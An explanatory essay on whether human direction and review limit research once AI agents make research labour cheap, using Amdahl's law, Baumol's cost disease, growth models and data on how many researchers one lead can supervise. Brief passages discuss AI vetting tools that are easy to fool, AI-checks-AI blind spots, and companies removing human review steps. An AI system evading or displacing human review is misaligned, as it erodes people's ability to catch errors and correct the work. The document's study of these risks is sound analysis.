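# Human direction and review when AI research labour is plentiful

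## The question: what limits research when labour is cheap

An AI research agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, such as a search engine and a program for running code, to carry out research tasks of many steps. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave swarms of these agents little more than a topic or field and an instruction to make progress. Within weeks, the swarms had produced material for 45 papers and 8 programmes of laboratory experiments. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that one person would need about 160 working days to check it all, assuming three working days per item.

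Labour has usually been the expensive part of research. A university or company that wanted more results hired more scientists. If agents make labour cheap, output should grow until some other input runs short. That input is then the bottleneck, or binding input, meaning that only more of it would raise output. One candidate is the time of the people who choose the questions, check the results and approve what happens next. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

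### How research runs today

A principal investigator, or PI, is the senior scientist who leads a research group and is responsible for its work. The PI wins the grants and decides what the group will study. Doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians do most of the reading, coding, experiments and writing, many of them partly to become PIs themselves. A company's research group has different job titles but much the same structure.

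When the group has a result it wants others to use, it submits a paper to a journal or conference. An editor sends the paper to a few specialists outside the group, who report on whether the work is sound, new and interesting. The editor then accepts or rejects it. This process is called peer review, and journals rarely pay the reviewers, who are also called referees. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes editors and referees as working voluntarily and largely without credit, at a task that colleagues rank below proving theorems. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, received 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025 and drew on more than 20,000 reviewers, according to *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026). Elsewhere in the system, funders decide which grants to award and managers decide which projects to move into development.

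Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that publication systems assume the author has already checked the work and reviewers are taking a second look. That assumption was fairly safe when a result took months to produce, because it is hard to spend months on a proof or an experiment without coming to understand it. Someone who hands the work to an agent can skip those months and may not understand the result. So cheap labour gives referees more papers to review and makes it less safe to assume that the authors have checked them.

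### Four jobs in one study

Suppose a group wants to find a drug target for pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. A drug target is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a medicine could act on. The PI picks fibrosis over asthma, tells the group to consider only proteins that known kinds of drug could reach, and drops the favourite candidate in the fourth month after learning that the heart needs it. These decisions are all direction, which means choosing the question, steering the work, and deciding when to change course or stop.

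Research labour is the work of carrying out the study once the question is chosen. The group reads the literature, compares gene activity in healthy and scarred tissue, silences candidate genes in cultured cells, and drafts the paper. This work takes by far the most hours.

Review begins when someone claims a finished result, in this case that blocking a certain protein slows the scarring. A reviewer judges whether the claim is correct, new, and worth using. A statistician who can check whether it is correct in an afternoon may not know whether the protein deserves a year of a chemist's time.

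Sign-off is the decision by an accountable person to publish, fund, scale or deploy a piece of work. The journal's editor signs off by accepting the paper, and an executive at a drug company signs off by committing money to a chemistry programme against the protein. If the programme fails, the board will expect an explanation from the executive, and probably not from the paper's referees.

The borders between direction, review, sign-off and labour are sometimes blurry. A PI who looks over half-finished data and abandons a line of work is judging a result, but this counts as direction because the purpose is to steer. Sign-off can also happen without review, which is more dangerous, as when a manager approves a report unread. Gusev and Bernal Neira observe that a signature looks the same as a review from the outside, and they expect that a system relying on human signatures would accumulate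 reviews that nobody did. The border between direction and labour can also move. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, describe SPARK, a pathology system from Cologne in which a language model proposed its own hypotheses about tissue and wrote the code to test them. It could build those hypotheses only from a few cell types and tissue compartments, which came from a processing step that relied on pathologists' annotations. The pathologists had, in effect, done part of the direction beforehand by limiting which hypotheses the model could propose.

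Demand for the four jobs also grows at different rates as output rises. Apart from labour, a group needs direction roughly once per project, review once per result and sign-off once per decision. In the swarm runs, an extreme case, the two researchers wrote short statements of scope across six areas, ended up with 53 items to review, and needed a single decision to put the whole collection online, mostly unreviewed, under their own names. Review runs short first if agents produce more results per project, while demand for direction also rises if they increase the number of projects.

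Direction may not be such a one-off cost, however. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as $E$ small decisions, of which a share $\nu$ are novel, meaning that the agent cannot guess what the person wants. The person has to specify each of the novel ones, and also has to verify output, correct errors and break the task into pieces, all in proportion to $E$. Total human effort is then

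$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E$$

where the three $c$ terms are the costs per decision of verifying, correcting and decomposing. Double the task and human effort doubles, however good the agent is; a better agent only shrinks the sum in the brackets. Liang concedes that this is close to bookkeeping, because the assumptions build the proportionality in. The simulations are more interesting for the mix of effort they imply. Take the cost of specifying one novel decision as the unit, and let 30% of decisions be novel. Going from a middling agent to a very capable one that catches 80% of its own errors cuts human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, and 0.30 of those remaining 0.36 units is specification. On these assumptions better agents would relieve people of most checking and correcting and leave them with the job of saying what they want. A fixed $\nu$ is a strong assumption,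 though, and Liang grants that an agent able to learn the person's wishes during the task would break it. The swarm runs avoided the cost in a different way. The two researchers had almost no specific wishes, and let the agents choose the problems.

### The argument in four premises

The case for people as the bottleneck runs as follows.

1. AI agents make research labour plentiful.
2. Useful output also needs direction and review, and more labour cannot replace them.
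3. The human supply of direction and review grows slowly.
4. AI cannot direct or review well enough, or people will not allow it to.

Therefore human time sets the pace of research.

Premises 2 and 4 are easy to confuse. Premise 2 is that research needs something to choose the question and check the answer, which producing more drafts does not do. Premise 4 is about who or what can do the choosing and checking. Someone who expects agents to review as well as professors by next year can accept premise 2 and still reject the conclusion.

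Premise 1 is well supported for theoretical work but much less so for laboratory work. Tao reports on the second batch of First Proof, a test of ten research problems whose solutions the contributing mathematicians had never posted online. For seven of the ten, expert referees gave at least one AI solution a passing grade (essentially flawless, or in need of only minor revisions), and the computing cost was tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Lotz and Wenzel note that machines can so far do only part of laboratory work. The fibrosis group would still have to wait for its cells to grow. The section on checking what agents produce discusses how much of the new output is any good.

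The simplest support for premise 2 is an arithmetic argument in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026). If a researcher produces $k$ times as many plausible manuscripts and reviewer capacity stays fixed, the checking time available per manuscript falls to roughly $1/k$ of what it was. Delegation can also make each check harder. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that this happens with the tasks most worth delegating, because the checker must reconstruct the agent's chain of reasoning before judging it, whereas a person who does the task works through that reasoning along the way.

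But labour can replace some review. A proof assistant is a program that checks every logical step of a proof written as code. If an agent writes its proof in that form, the referee can skip most of the reading. A person or an AI still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims, but that takes much less time. So premise 2 probably holds to a degree that varies by field. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which the next section discusses with Baumol's cost disease.

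Premise 3 contains a claim about PIs and a claim about referees. The first is tested below against evidence on how many researchers one lead can direct, and the second against the record of peer review. On peer review, *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites eight years of data from a major submission system. Reviewers there accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024, and editors came to send out more than twice as many. If both changes cover the same period, the number of reviews people agreed to write barely changed.

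The supply of human review could even shrink. In Achim's economic model, reviewers volunteer because they expect their time to do science some good. When papers become easier to produce, weak ones are harder to tell from strong ones, so an hour of reviewing establishes less and some reviewers withdraw. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, worry that agents that take over routine work will also reduce the future number of people who can check them, because expertise builds up through years of doing that work. Both mechanisms are plausible but so far mostly theoretical.

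Most of the dispute is about premise 4, and the "or" in it matters. Whether AI *can* direct and review is an empirical question whose answer goes out of date quickly. *AI for Auto-Research* (May 2026) reports that AI systems are better at producing research-like output than at verifying that it is new, faithful and meaningful. Gusev and Bernal Neira would reply that such a finding describes the models of its date and should not count against later ones. They add that agents caught every error known so far in their own collection, including the major ones, before any person had looked, though it is unknown how many errors nobody has caught. The section on choosing questions assesses this evidence for direction, and the section on handing review to AI assesses it for review.

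Whether people will *allow* it is a separate question, since a rule can reserve a decision for a person however good the machine becomes. The EU's AI Act, for example, provides for human oversight of high-risk systems. Tao's position is harder to classify. He welcomes AI tools as filters for submissions but does not believe that human referees can be removed from publication, because he regards acceptance by the mathematical community as an inherently human process. If he is right, even a perfectly accurate AI referee could not do the whole job. A section on decisions that people keep by rule covers this half of the premise.

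Even if all four premises hold today, the conclusion could stop being true, most obviously if agents learn to review. The section on growth models and a simple race between producing and checking covers how long it might last.

### Three positions

Achim, Tao, and Catalini and colleagues argue in different ways that verification is the limit, because results will accumulate faster than people can establish which ones deserve trust. Gusev and Bernal Neira think AI review could overcome this limit, provided that experts keep checking random samples of what the agents accept and publish the error rate. Others expect research to reach different limits first, above all experiments that cannot be sped up.

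Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI produces false confidence because the two share blind spots. Ananya (2026) covers the same concern as a journalist in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

Usage caps on the researchers' subscriptions also limited the swarm runs, setting the agents' pace while they were in force. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 American and British researchers and found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). Respondents said they save about seven hours a week with AI, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). Many of those hypotheses are presumably waiting for an experiment, which a faster referee would not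 speed up. Checking what the AI produced uses up over a quarter of the gain for 46% of the scientists who save any time. The fibrosis group could easily be held up by both experiments and checking, and a mathematics department only by checking.

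## When the scarcest input sets the pace: Amdahl's law and Baumol's cost disease

Suppose the fibrosis study takes 1,000 hours of work. Research labour accounts for 900 of them, and people spend the other 100 steering the study, checking its results and signing it off. If agents do the research labour 100 times faster, the 900 hours shrink to 9. The other 100 hours don't change, so the study takes 109 hours, about a ninth of the old time. Even with infinitely fast agents, it would still take 100 hours.

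Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If people must do a share $s$ of the work and the rest goes $k$ times faster, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $k = 100$, the speed-up is 1/0.109, or about 9. The speed-up never exceeds $1/s$, which is 10, however large $k$ becomes.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, wrote about machines with many processors working side by side. Amdahl (1967) gave no equation but estimated that about 40% of the instructions a computer carried out were housekeeping that had to be done in sequence. He thought designers might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, so extra processors could raise throughput five to seven times at most. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much. The same holds for the fibrosis group.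 Doubling the speed of its agents again would raise the speed-up from 9.2 to 9.6, while halving the human hours would raise it to 17.

Cutting the human share from 5% to 1% would raise the overall speedup to 50-fold. The fewer human steps remain, the more a company gains by removing the next one. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research expect competition to push AI companies into removing human steps for this reason. The human share does change. Anthropic reported that the number of actions its coding agent, Claude Code, took between human inputs rose from about 10 to about 20 in six months. If each input takes no longer than before, that halves the human time per action.

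Amdahl's formula also assumes that the size of the job is fixed. Liang compares it with Gustafson's law, which assumes that people use faster machines to do more work in the same time. A PI who spends 10% of the week on direction and review, while agents do the other 90% at 100 times the old speed, gets about 90 times as much done. This works when the extra labour needs no extra attention, such as when agents run one agreed analysis on a thousand genes instead of the ten the group used to manage. If someone has to read every added result, the speedup is again limited to ten times.

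### How easily one input replaces another

Amdahl's law treats the 100 human hours as irreplaceable. Economists prefer to leave that open and measure it, with a constant-elasticity production function:

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}A^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $Y$ is useful research output, $A$ is the labour that agents supply, and $H$ is the human time spent on direction and review. The weights of one half make the two inputs equally important at the start. The elasticity of substitution is $\sigma$. If human time becomes 1% more expensive relative to agents, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use $\sigma$% more agent labour per human hour. At $\sigma = 1$ the formula is undefined as written, and its limit is the square root of $A \times H$.

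Start with one unit of each input, which gives an output of 1, and raise $A$ to 100. What happens next depends almost entirely on $\sigma$:

| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with 100 units of agents, 1 of people | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Output if agents then double | 2.0 | 14 | 57 |
| Output if people double instead | 3.9 | 14 | 33 |
| Output with no people at all | 0 | 0 | 25 |
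| People's share of cost | 99% | 50% | 9% |

The last row assumes that the laboratory pays each input according to what its last unit adds.

At an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory with a hundred times the labour about doubles its output, and adding more agents then gains it almost nothing. Its director should stop buying agents and look for people who can direct and review their work. This case is Amdahl's law again, with $s$ equal to one half. At an elasticity of 1, output has no ceiling, but returns diminish, and each tenfold increase in agents roughly triples output. Doubling the people raises output exactly as much as doubling the agents, so it makes little sense to call either one the bottleneck. At an elasticity of 2, people are useful but not essential, and the laboratory would still produce 25 of its 30 units of output without them.

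### Baumol: why the slow part gets expensive

The economist William Baumol came to a similar result through prices. A half-hour horn quintet takes five players half an hour, and audiences do not want fewer players or a faster performance, while factory output per hour rises year after year. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) traces the idea to his work with William Bowen on the performing arts, published as a book in 1966.

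Baumol's model has a stagnant sector, where output per hour never changes, and a progressive one, where it grows at a steady rate $r$. Workers can change jobs, so pay rises in both. In the progressive sector, pay rises as fast as output per hour, so the cost of each unit stays flat. Orchestras, in the stagnant sector, have to match that pay without producing more per hour, so the cost of a concert keeps rising relative to the cost of an air conditioner. This part of the argument doesn't depend on any assumption about demand.

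The claim that the stagnant activity takes a growing *share* of spending does need an assumption about demand. If people bought proportionally fewer concerts as prices rose, the share would stay constant and concerts would slowly vanish. Baumol thought something like this had happened to stately homes and hand-worked furniture. The share grows only if buyers keep buying, either because demand hardly reacts to price, as he thought was true of higher education, because it rises strongly with income, or because a government pays the difference. If the economy keeps the outputs of the two sectors in a fixed ratio, nearly all workers end up in the stagnant sector and overall growth falls towards zero.

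In research, direction and review correspond to the quintet, and the demand assumption becomes a rule that every study still gets its 100 human hours. If an hour of labour and an hour of review cost the same at first, the human part starts at 10% of the fibrosis study's cost. After agents make labour 100 times cheaper, it is 100/109, or 92%, although human pay has not risen and the study costs a ninth of what it did. With this fixed ratio, Baumol's growth formula is Amdahl's law applied over time. Output at first grows at 90% of the rate at which the agents improve. By the time they are 100 times as productive, it grows at only 8% of that rate, and total output is up about ninefold.

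A laboratory can escape this limit by giving each study less human time. Baumol expected amateurs to take over some stagnant services, and quality to fall as a result. Gusev and Bernal Neira arguably did the research equivalent when they put agents' work online mostly unreviewed.

Research also differs from a concert because hardly anyone wants a review for its own sake. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* considers the case where the slow service is an intermediate product, which other producers use. For research, this makes small improvements in reviewing valuable. At the 92% stage, making human review 10% cheaper cuts the cost of a study by about 9%, while making agents 10% cheaper cuts it by less than 1%.

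### Aghion, Jones and Jones: the same idea applied to ideas

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, carried Baumol's argument into the production of ideas. They break research into a large number of tasks, such as obtaining data, solving equations and running experiments, and write

$$\dot{I} = I^{\phi}\left[\int_0^1 X_i^{\rho}\,di\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma} < 0$$

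where $\dot{I}$ is the flow of new ideas, $I$ is the stock of existing ones and $X_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done. The exponent $\phi$ describes how far existing ideas help or hinder the search for the next. Machines do a share $\beta$ of the tasks and researchers do the rest. Because $\rho$ is negative, the elasticity between tasks is below 1.

If AI labour grows without limit while the automated share of tasks, $\beta$, stays fixed, the automated tasks eventually stop limiting research. The flow of ideas then becomes proportional to the number of human researchers times $(1-\beta)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$, where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With 90% of tasks automated and an elasticity of zero, this factor is 10, which is Amdahl's ceiling, because the researchers can all work on the remaining tenth of the tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5 it is 100, because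 abundant machine output also partly substitutes for the human tasks.

A one-time rise in $\beta$ therefore raises the level of idea production. If $\phi$ is below 1, it does not change the long-run growth rate, which stays tied to growth in the number of researchers. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the same rise would speed up growth permanently. With an elasticity above 1, researchers are no longer a necessary input and growth explodes without any further automation. Aghion and colleagues take this last result as one reason to think the elasticity is below 1. That inference is reasonable for whole economies, which have accumulated machines for two centuries without explosive growth, but weaker for a single laboratory full of agents.

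They also allow for bottlenecks that don't involve people. Even if a superintelligence became infinitely productive at some tasks, growth would depend on the essential tasks that remain hard to improve, and the laws of physics may limit how much those can improve. Computers have become about $10^{11}$ times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Charles Jones, one of the three, makes a similar point in *AI and Our Economic Future*. Desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but they have not made anyone 100 million times more productive.

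### Cost, level and growth

Calling human review the bottleneck can mean that review takes a growing share of research costs, caps how much research gets done, or caps how fast research can grow. People often shift between these claims, though each needs quite different evidence.

The claim about cost is the weakest. The fibrosis group's human share rose from 10% to 92% while the group became nine times faster. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which labour still earns about two thirds of income while machines take over nearly every task and output grows at a steady rate. A rising share of cost benefits reviewers but is a poor guide to whether research is slowing.

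People cap the level of output only if the elasticity is below 1 and people continue to do some tasks. Both may well be true today. But the ceiling was 2, 10 and 100 in the examples so far, so knowing that a cap exists can't guide decisions without an estimate of how high it is.

A ceiling on output caps the growth rate only if the ceiling stays fixed. It rises whenever the number of reviewers grows, reviewers get faster, or agents learn another task that only humans could do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both yielding more AI research per unit of computing power and shrinking the share of tasks that only humans can do. When tasks are complementary, the first effect brings output closer to the ceiling and the second raises the ceiling.

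Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) estimates that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The figure is preliminary. Jones and Tonetti assumed an elasticity below 1, and they used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated, a step they call heroic. If the estimate is anywhere near right, most growth came from automating new tasks.

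So review could cap a laboratory's output in every quarter even while that output grew from quarter to quarter. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that in growth models where the automated share keeps rising, bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

### Four signs that an input binds

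The most visible sign of a scarce input is a queue in front of it. If reviewers are scarce, finished drafts pile up awaiting review. The queue's position suggests which input is scarce. The surveyed scientists who reported a growing backlog of hypotheses awaiting laboratory tests were probably short of experiments. A queue is weaker evidence when joining it is free or nearly free. Authors usually pay little or nothing to submit a paper, so journals could have long queues even if reviewing added little to science.

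A scarce input should also become more expensive. Unpaid refereeing has no price to rise, so scarcity shows up as refusals instead. Referees are accepting a smaller share of review invitations, which fits this, although they might also be refusing because the papers have become worse. At companies, which do pay for review, one could check whether pay is rising faster for senior researchers who supervise agents than for colleagues who mainly write code.

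The third sign is idle capacity elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's report that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast Claude would make those sessions only 1.25 times faster, while instant human answers would make them five times faster. But an idle session costs much less than an idle laboratory. Engineers may also leave sessions open while they sleep, eat or attend to other sessions, and only the last of these suggests that human attention is scarce.

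The fourth sign, which comes closest to the definition, is that adding one unit of the input raises output when adding a unit of the others does not. At an elasticity of 0.5 in the table, doubling people takes output from 2.0 to 3.9 and doubling agents does almost nothing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how each extra unit of computing power for running AI models becomes less valuable to research as that computing power grows out of proportion to human labour. A laboratory could test for this sign by lending one team an extra reviewer for a month and another team more agents. It would have to count checked results, because more agents will always produce more drafts.

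### Can more labour stand in for direction and review?

Premise 2 is in effect the claim that the elasticity of substitution between labour and human direction and review is well below 1. Jones and Tonetti's model helps to separate this from premise 4. In their model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, so whichever is cheaper does the work, but the elasticity between tasks is below 1. Whether agents can review is a question about a single task, so it belongs to premise 4. Premise 2 concerns whether extra work on the *other* tasks could reduce the amount of review needed.

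Replication is the obvious way to substitute agents' work for expert review. Suppose an agent can redo the fibrosis group's data analysis from the raw files in an hour, and ten agents do so in place of one reading by a specialist. If nine of them get the original answer, the PI learns that the result probably does not depend on a coding error or an arbitrary choice of threshold. But the specialist might have noticed that the scarred tissue came from older patients than the healthy tissue, so the difference in gene activity could be due to age. All ten agents could repeat that mistake. The replications also would not show whether the finding is new or worth using. Replication by agents can therefore replace only the part of review that looks for errors of execution, and only for computation, since repeating the cell cultures takes weeks.

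It also creates something new to read. Herbert Simon pointed out in 1971 that information uses up its recipients' attention, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Ten replication reports of twenty pages each would take longer to read than the original paper. They save attention only if they are condensed into something short, such as a count of how many agreed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. It quotes Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

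Labour can also replace direction, because agents can try many more projects. Suppose one in four of a PI's hunches succeeds, but only one in forty of an agent's unguided guesses does. The agent then needs ten times as many projects to produce the same number of successes, which is still cheap when labour costs a hundredth of its old price. But somebody has to find the one good result among forty instead of among four, so the laboratory needs more review to make up for having less direction.

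This exchange is attractive where a machine can run the test. If the goal is a faster program, agents can try forty versions overnight and keep the fastest. Liang's paper includes a formula for human effort when a machine can check some or all of the output. For a task in which 30% of the decisions are novel, it gives 0.37 units of effort per decision with no automatic checking and 0.08 with perfect checking. Liang also argues that perfect checking does not reduce the effort of specifying the task, because knowing whether an answer is right does not reveal the right answer. The formula does not really support this, and it seems to be the better guide, because an agent with a reliable test can keep guessing. There is no such test for a drug target, where the answer arrives years later, after a clinical trial.

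A more general objection is that the list of necessary tasks may change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, disputes how tightly weak links will constrain growth and points out that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing old tasks, such as replacing an ox with a tractor, but not for new tasks. They observe that adding a task could easily lower output when tasks are complements. The objection has some force for research. Refereed journals are one way of getting results checked, and a field that replaced them with a public leaderboard would need fewer referees and more test designers.

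Direct measurements of the elasticity are scarce, and none of those mentioned here covers agents and reviewers. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour in general. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) comes closer, with estimates for computing power and researchers. When it counted all research computing, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that one easily replaces the other. When it counted computing in terms of experiments near the frontier, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that they cannot replace each other at all. Anyone who tries to measure premise 2 will face a similar choice. Agents will look like excellent substitutes for people if output is measured in manuscripts, and probably much poorer ones if it is measured in findings that a drug company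 would act on.

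## How many researchers one lead can direct: evidence from human science

University laboratories have been adding labour to a fixed amount of direction for decades. A PI who wins another grant hires more students and postdocs but has no more time to direct them. If the PI's attention limits the group's output, the extra people should add little. Premise 3 says that the human supply of direction grows slowly. For PIs, that depends on how many researchers one lead can direct and how quickly the number of leads grows. Human science has evidence on both, though nobody collected it with AI agents in mind.

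### Bigger groups

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, emailed 2,849 academics in British biology departments to ask how many people worked in their groups. They received usable answers from 398 principal investigators (PIs) and matched these with each PI's papers over the previous five years. The average group had 7.3 members including the PI, the largest had 31, and the average output was 22 papers.

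Larger groups published more, but not in proportion to their size. On a logarithmic scale the slope was 0.57, so a group twice the size published about 48% more papers. Those papers appeared in barely more prestigious journals and were barely better cited. At first sight, this suggests that the lead is a bottleneck.

But when Cook and colleagues fitted the raw numbers, a straight line described them as well as any curve they tried:

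$$\text{papers in five years} \approx 10.1 + 1.9 \times \text{(members other than the PI)}$$

On this line, a PI alone would publish about 10 papers, a group of seven about 21, and a group of 31 about 67. Papers per head fall from 10 to 3 to 2, yet the thirtieth recruit adds as much as the first. Returns diminish on the logarithmic scale because the group has only one PI, whose large personal contribution is spread over more people. In the previous section's terms, output follows a straight line when labour and the lead's time are substitutes, and this line shows no sign of a PI running out of attention.

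The line could easily appear even if each PI had such a limit. Suppose every PI hires until their attention runs out, and some can manage four people while others can manage twenty. A survey would find that PIs who can manage more people have larger groups and more publications, so the points would fall along a rising line even though no PI in the sample would have gained anything by adding a person. Cook and colleagues compared different PIs at one time and did not follow any PI through an expansion, so they can't rule this out. They also say they cannot tell how much the PI contributes in larger groups.

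They advised funders to pay for more PIs with small groups, unless a postdoc or student costs less than 20% of what a PI costs, which they thought unlikely in Britain. An agent may well cost less than that, in which case their figures support putting more labour under each lead.

Other studies disagree with each other. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, a literature review, sorted 51 papers by whether larger units produced more relative to their inputs. Only six of the papers with a single overall conclusion looked at individual PIs. Of these, two found diminishing returns, one found increasing returns, one found constant returns, and two had no clear result. Among twelve papers on research teams, three found diminishing returns, three found increasing returns, and three found constant returns.

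### Bigger budgets

Studies of funding have larger samples. The best known comes from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS, 2010), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute's director at the time, Jeremy Berg, studied the 2,938 scientists who held at least one of its main research grants in 2006. He compared each scientist's total NIH project funding that year with the number of papers linked to those grants from 2007 to mid-2010. The median scientist had $220,000 in annual funding and six papers. Both the number of papers and the standing of the journals rose with funding and peaked at around $700,000.

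Berg called the analysis preliminary and asked readers to view it with some scepticism, partly because it left out money from other funders. In a follow-up two months later, NIGMS described a plateau instead of a peak and emphasised that output varied widely at every level of funding. Cook and colleagues objected that Berg had given no statistical evidence for a maximum.

*Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) found that Canadian researchers with larger grants had more scientific impact, and that impact did not level off as grants grew. But the grants were all far below $700,000, so the data can't settle whether impact levels off at higher funding. Funding explained at most 28% of the variation in impact between researchers.

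*The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* describes two later studies by NIH staff, which measured marginal returns, meaning the extra output from each additional dollar. According to *Can the big ship NIH turn at all?*, a post on the blog virology.ws, a study of NIGMS grant holders found that these returns began to decline at $300,000, less than half of Berg's figure. Marginal returns help a funder decide whether the next dollar would do more in another laboratory, which might be true long before the first laboratory's PI runs out of attention. The important figure for the bottleneck argument is the point where more money adds nothing, and Berg's disputed $700,000 is the only estimate of it here.

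Selection complicates all of these comparisons. Reviewers give more money to scientists they think are better, which should make large laboratories look more productive than the money alone would. If returns fall anyway, the true limit on supervision could be tighter than it appears from the curves. But well-funded laboratories may also do expensive kinds of science, with animals or patients, that yield few papers per dollar under any PI. The studies measure neither of these opposing biases.

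Jacob and Lefgren, cited in the Freeman and Van Reenen paper discussed below, came closer to isolating the effect of money. They compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one, so the two groups should have been about equally able. The winners published only slightly more. This is weak evidence that they lacked time to use the grant well, because the gap would also be small if the losers found money elsewhere.

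NIH has nevertheless treated supervision as a limit. *Request for Information* (2026) proposed limiting each PI to two, three or four research project grants at once. It cited studies of diminishing returns and suggested that these could arise partly because PIs cannot oversee teams that have become too large and complex. In 2025, 10.7% of PIs held three or more such grants and 1.2% held five or more.

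Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* replied that the evidence is correlational and based on counts of papers and citations, which are poor proxies for discoveries. It proposed an experiment that would apply a bias towards new investigators to randomly chosen applications. NIH had announced a similar limit in 2017 and abandoned it within about a month.

This time NIH received nearly 3,300 comments. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports that about 40% opposed the cap and 27% supported it. Many opponents doubted that the number of grants is a good indicator of an investigator's ability to oversee them. Around 400 responses asked NIH to consider requiring a minimum share of the PI's effort for each grant, which would target the lead's time more directly. Respondents on both sides expected investigators to put a colleague's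 name on a grant while keeping control of the work, in which case a count of official PIs would not show who was directing each project.

### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

Between 1998 and 2003 the NIH's annual budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, a 76% increase after adjusting for consumer price inflation. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, examined how this affected the people in the laboratories.

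Few of them became new leads. The number of scientists winning their first R01, the standard NIH grant for an independent researcher and their team, rose by 12%, from 1,505 to 1,680 a year. Over roughly the same period the average new award grew by 59%, from about $217,000 to $345,000, so most of the money probably went to enlarging existing groups. Freeman and Van Reenen show that the number of postdocs climbed quickly while the number of principal investigators barely changed. That contrast depends on who is counted, since they also report that full-time senior faculty in the life sciences grew by 13% and postdocs in the biological sciences by 18%.

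Freeman and Van Reenen found it hard to show that research output rose with funding. American biomedical papers grew at a steady rate after 1999, and biology's share of American science articles did not rise even though its share of the research budget did. They attribute this to the speed of the funding increase, arguing that building five new laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as building one. A shortage of direction would have produced much the same pattern. Neither explanation is certain, because nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling of the budget.

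Then the budget stopped growing, and the laboratories still had to pay the people they had hired. Freeman and Van Reenen describe how PIs responded by writing more proposals. Scientists who won a new NIH award in 1997 had needed 1.6 submissions on average, and winners in 2007 had needed 2.1. The share of winners who succeeded on their first attempt fell from 55% to 28%, and having to resubmit could delay a project by about a year. Freeman and Van Reenen don't report hours, but a PI who writes more proposals presumably has less time for the people in the laboratory and for reviewing other people's proposals.

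From 2001 the National Science Foundation, which funds most other fields, shifted towards larger grants, partly so that researchers would spend less time applying. The average award grew by 72% between 1997 and 2006, but larger grants also attracted more applicants, and the success rate fell from 30% to 21%. Researchers who won a single award needed an average of 1.7 proposals around 1999 and 2.2 by about 2005, so they were spending more time applying than before.

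After 2003 the number of leads hardly grew. According to the virology.ws post, NIH grant applicants increased from 60,000 to 90,000 between 2003 and 2015, while the number of awardees stayed at 27,500. This is good evidence for premise 3, but it shows that posts and grants limited the number of leads, not that few people were able to lead. About three quarters of American postdocs got academic jobs in the 1970s. For the larger cohorts of the 2000s, Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30% to find positions in academic research. Many of the others could probably have run a group.

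### Two shocks to American mathematics

Two studies of mathematicians get around much of the selection problem, because an outside event decided who received extra labour or extra competition.

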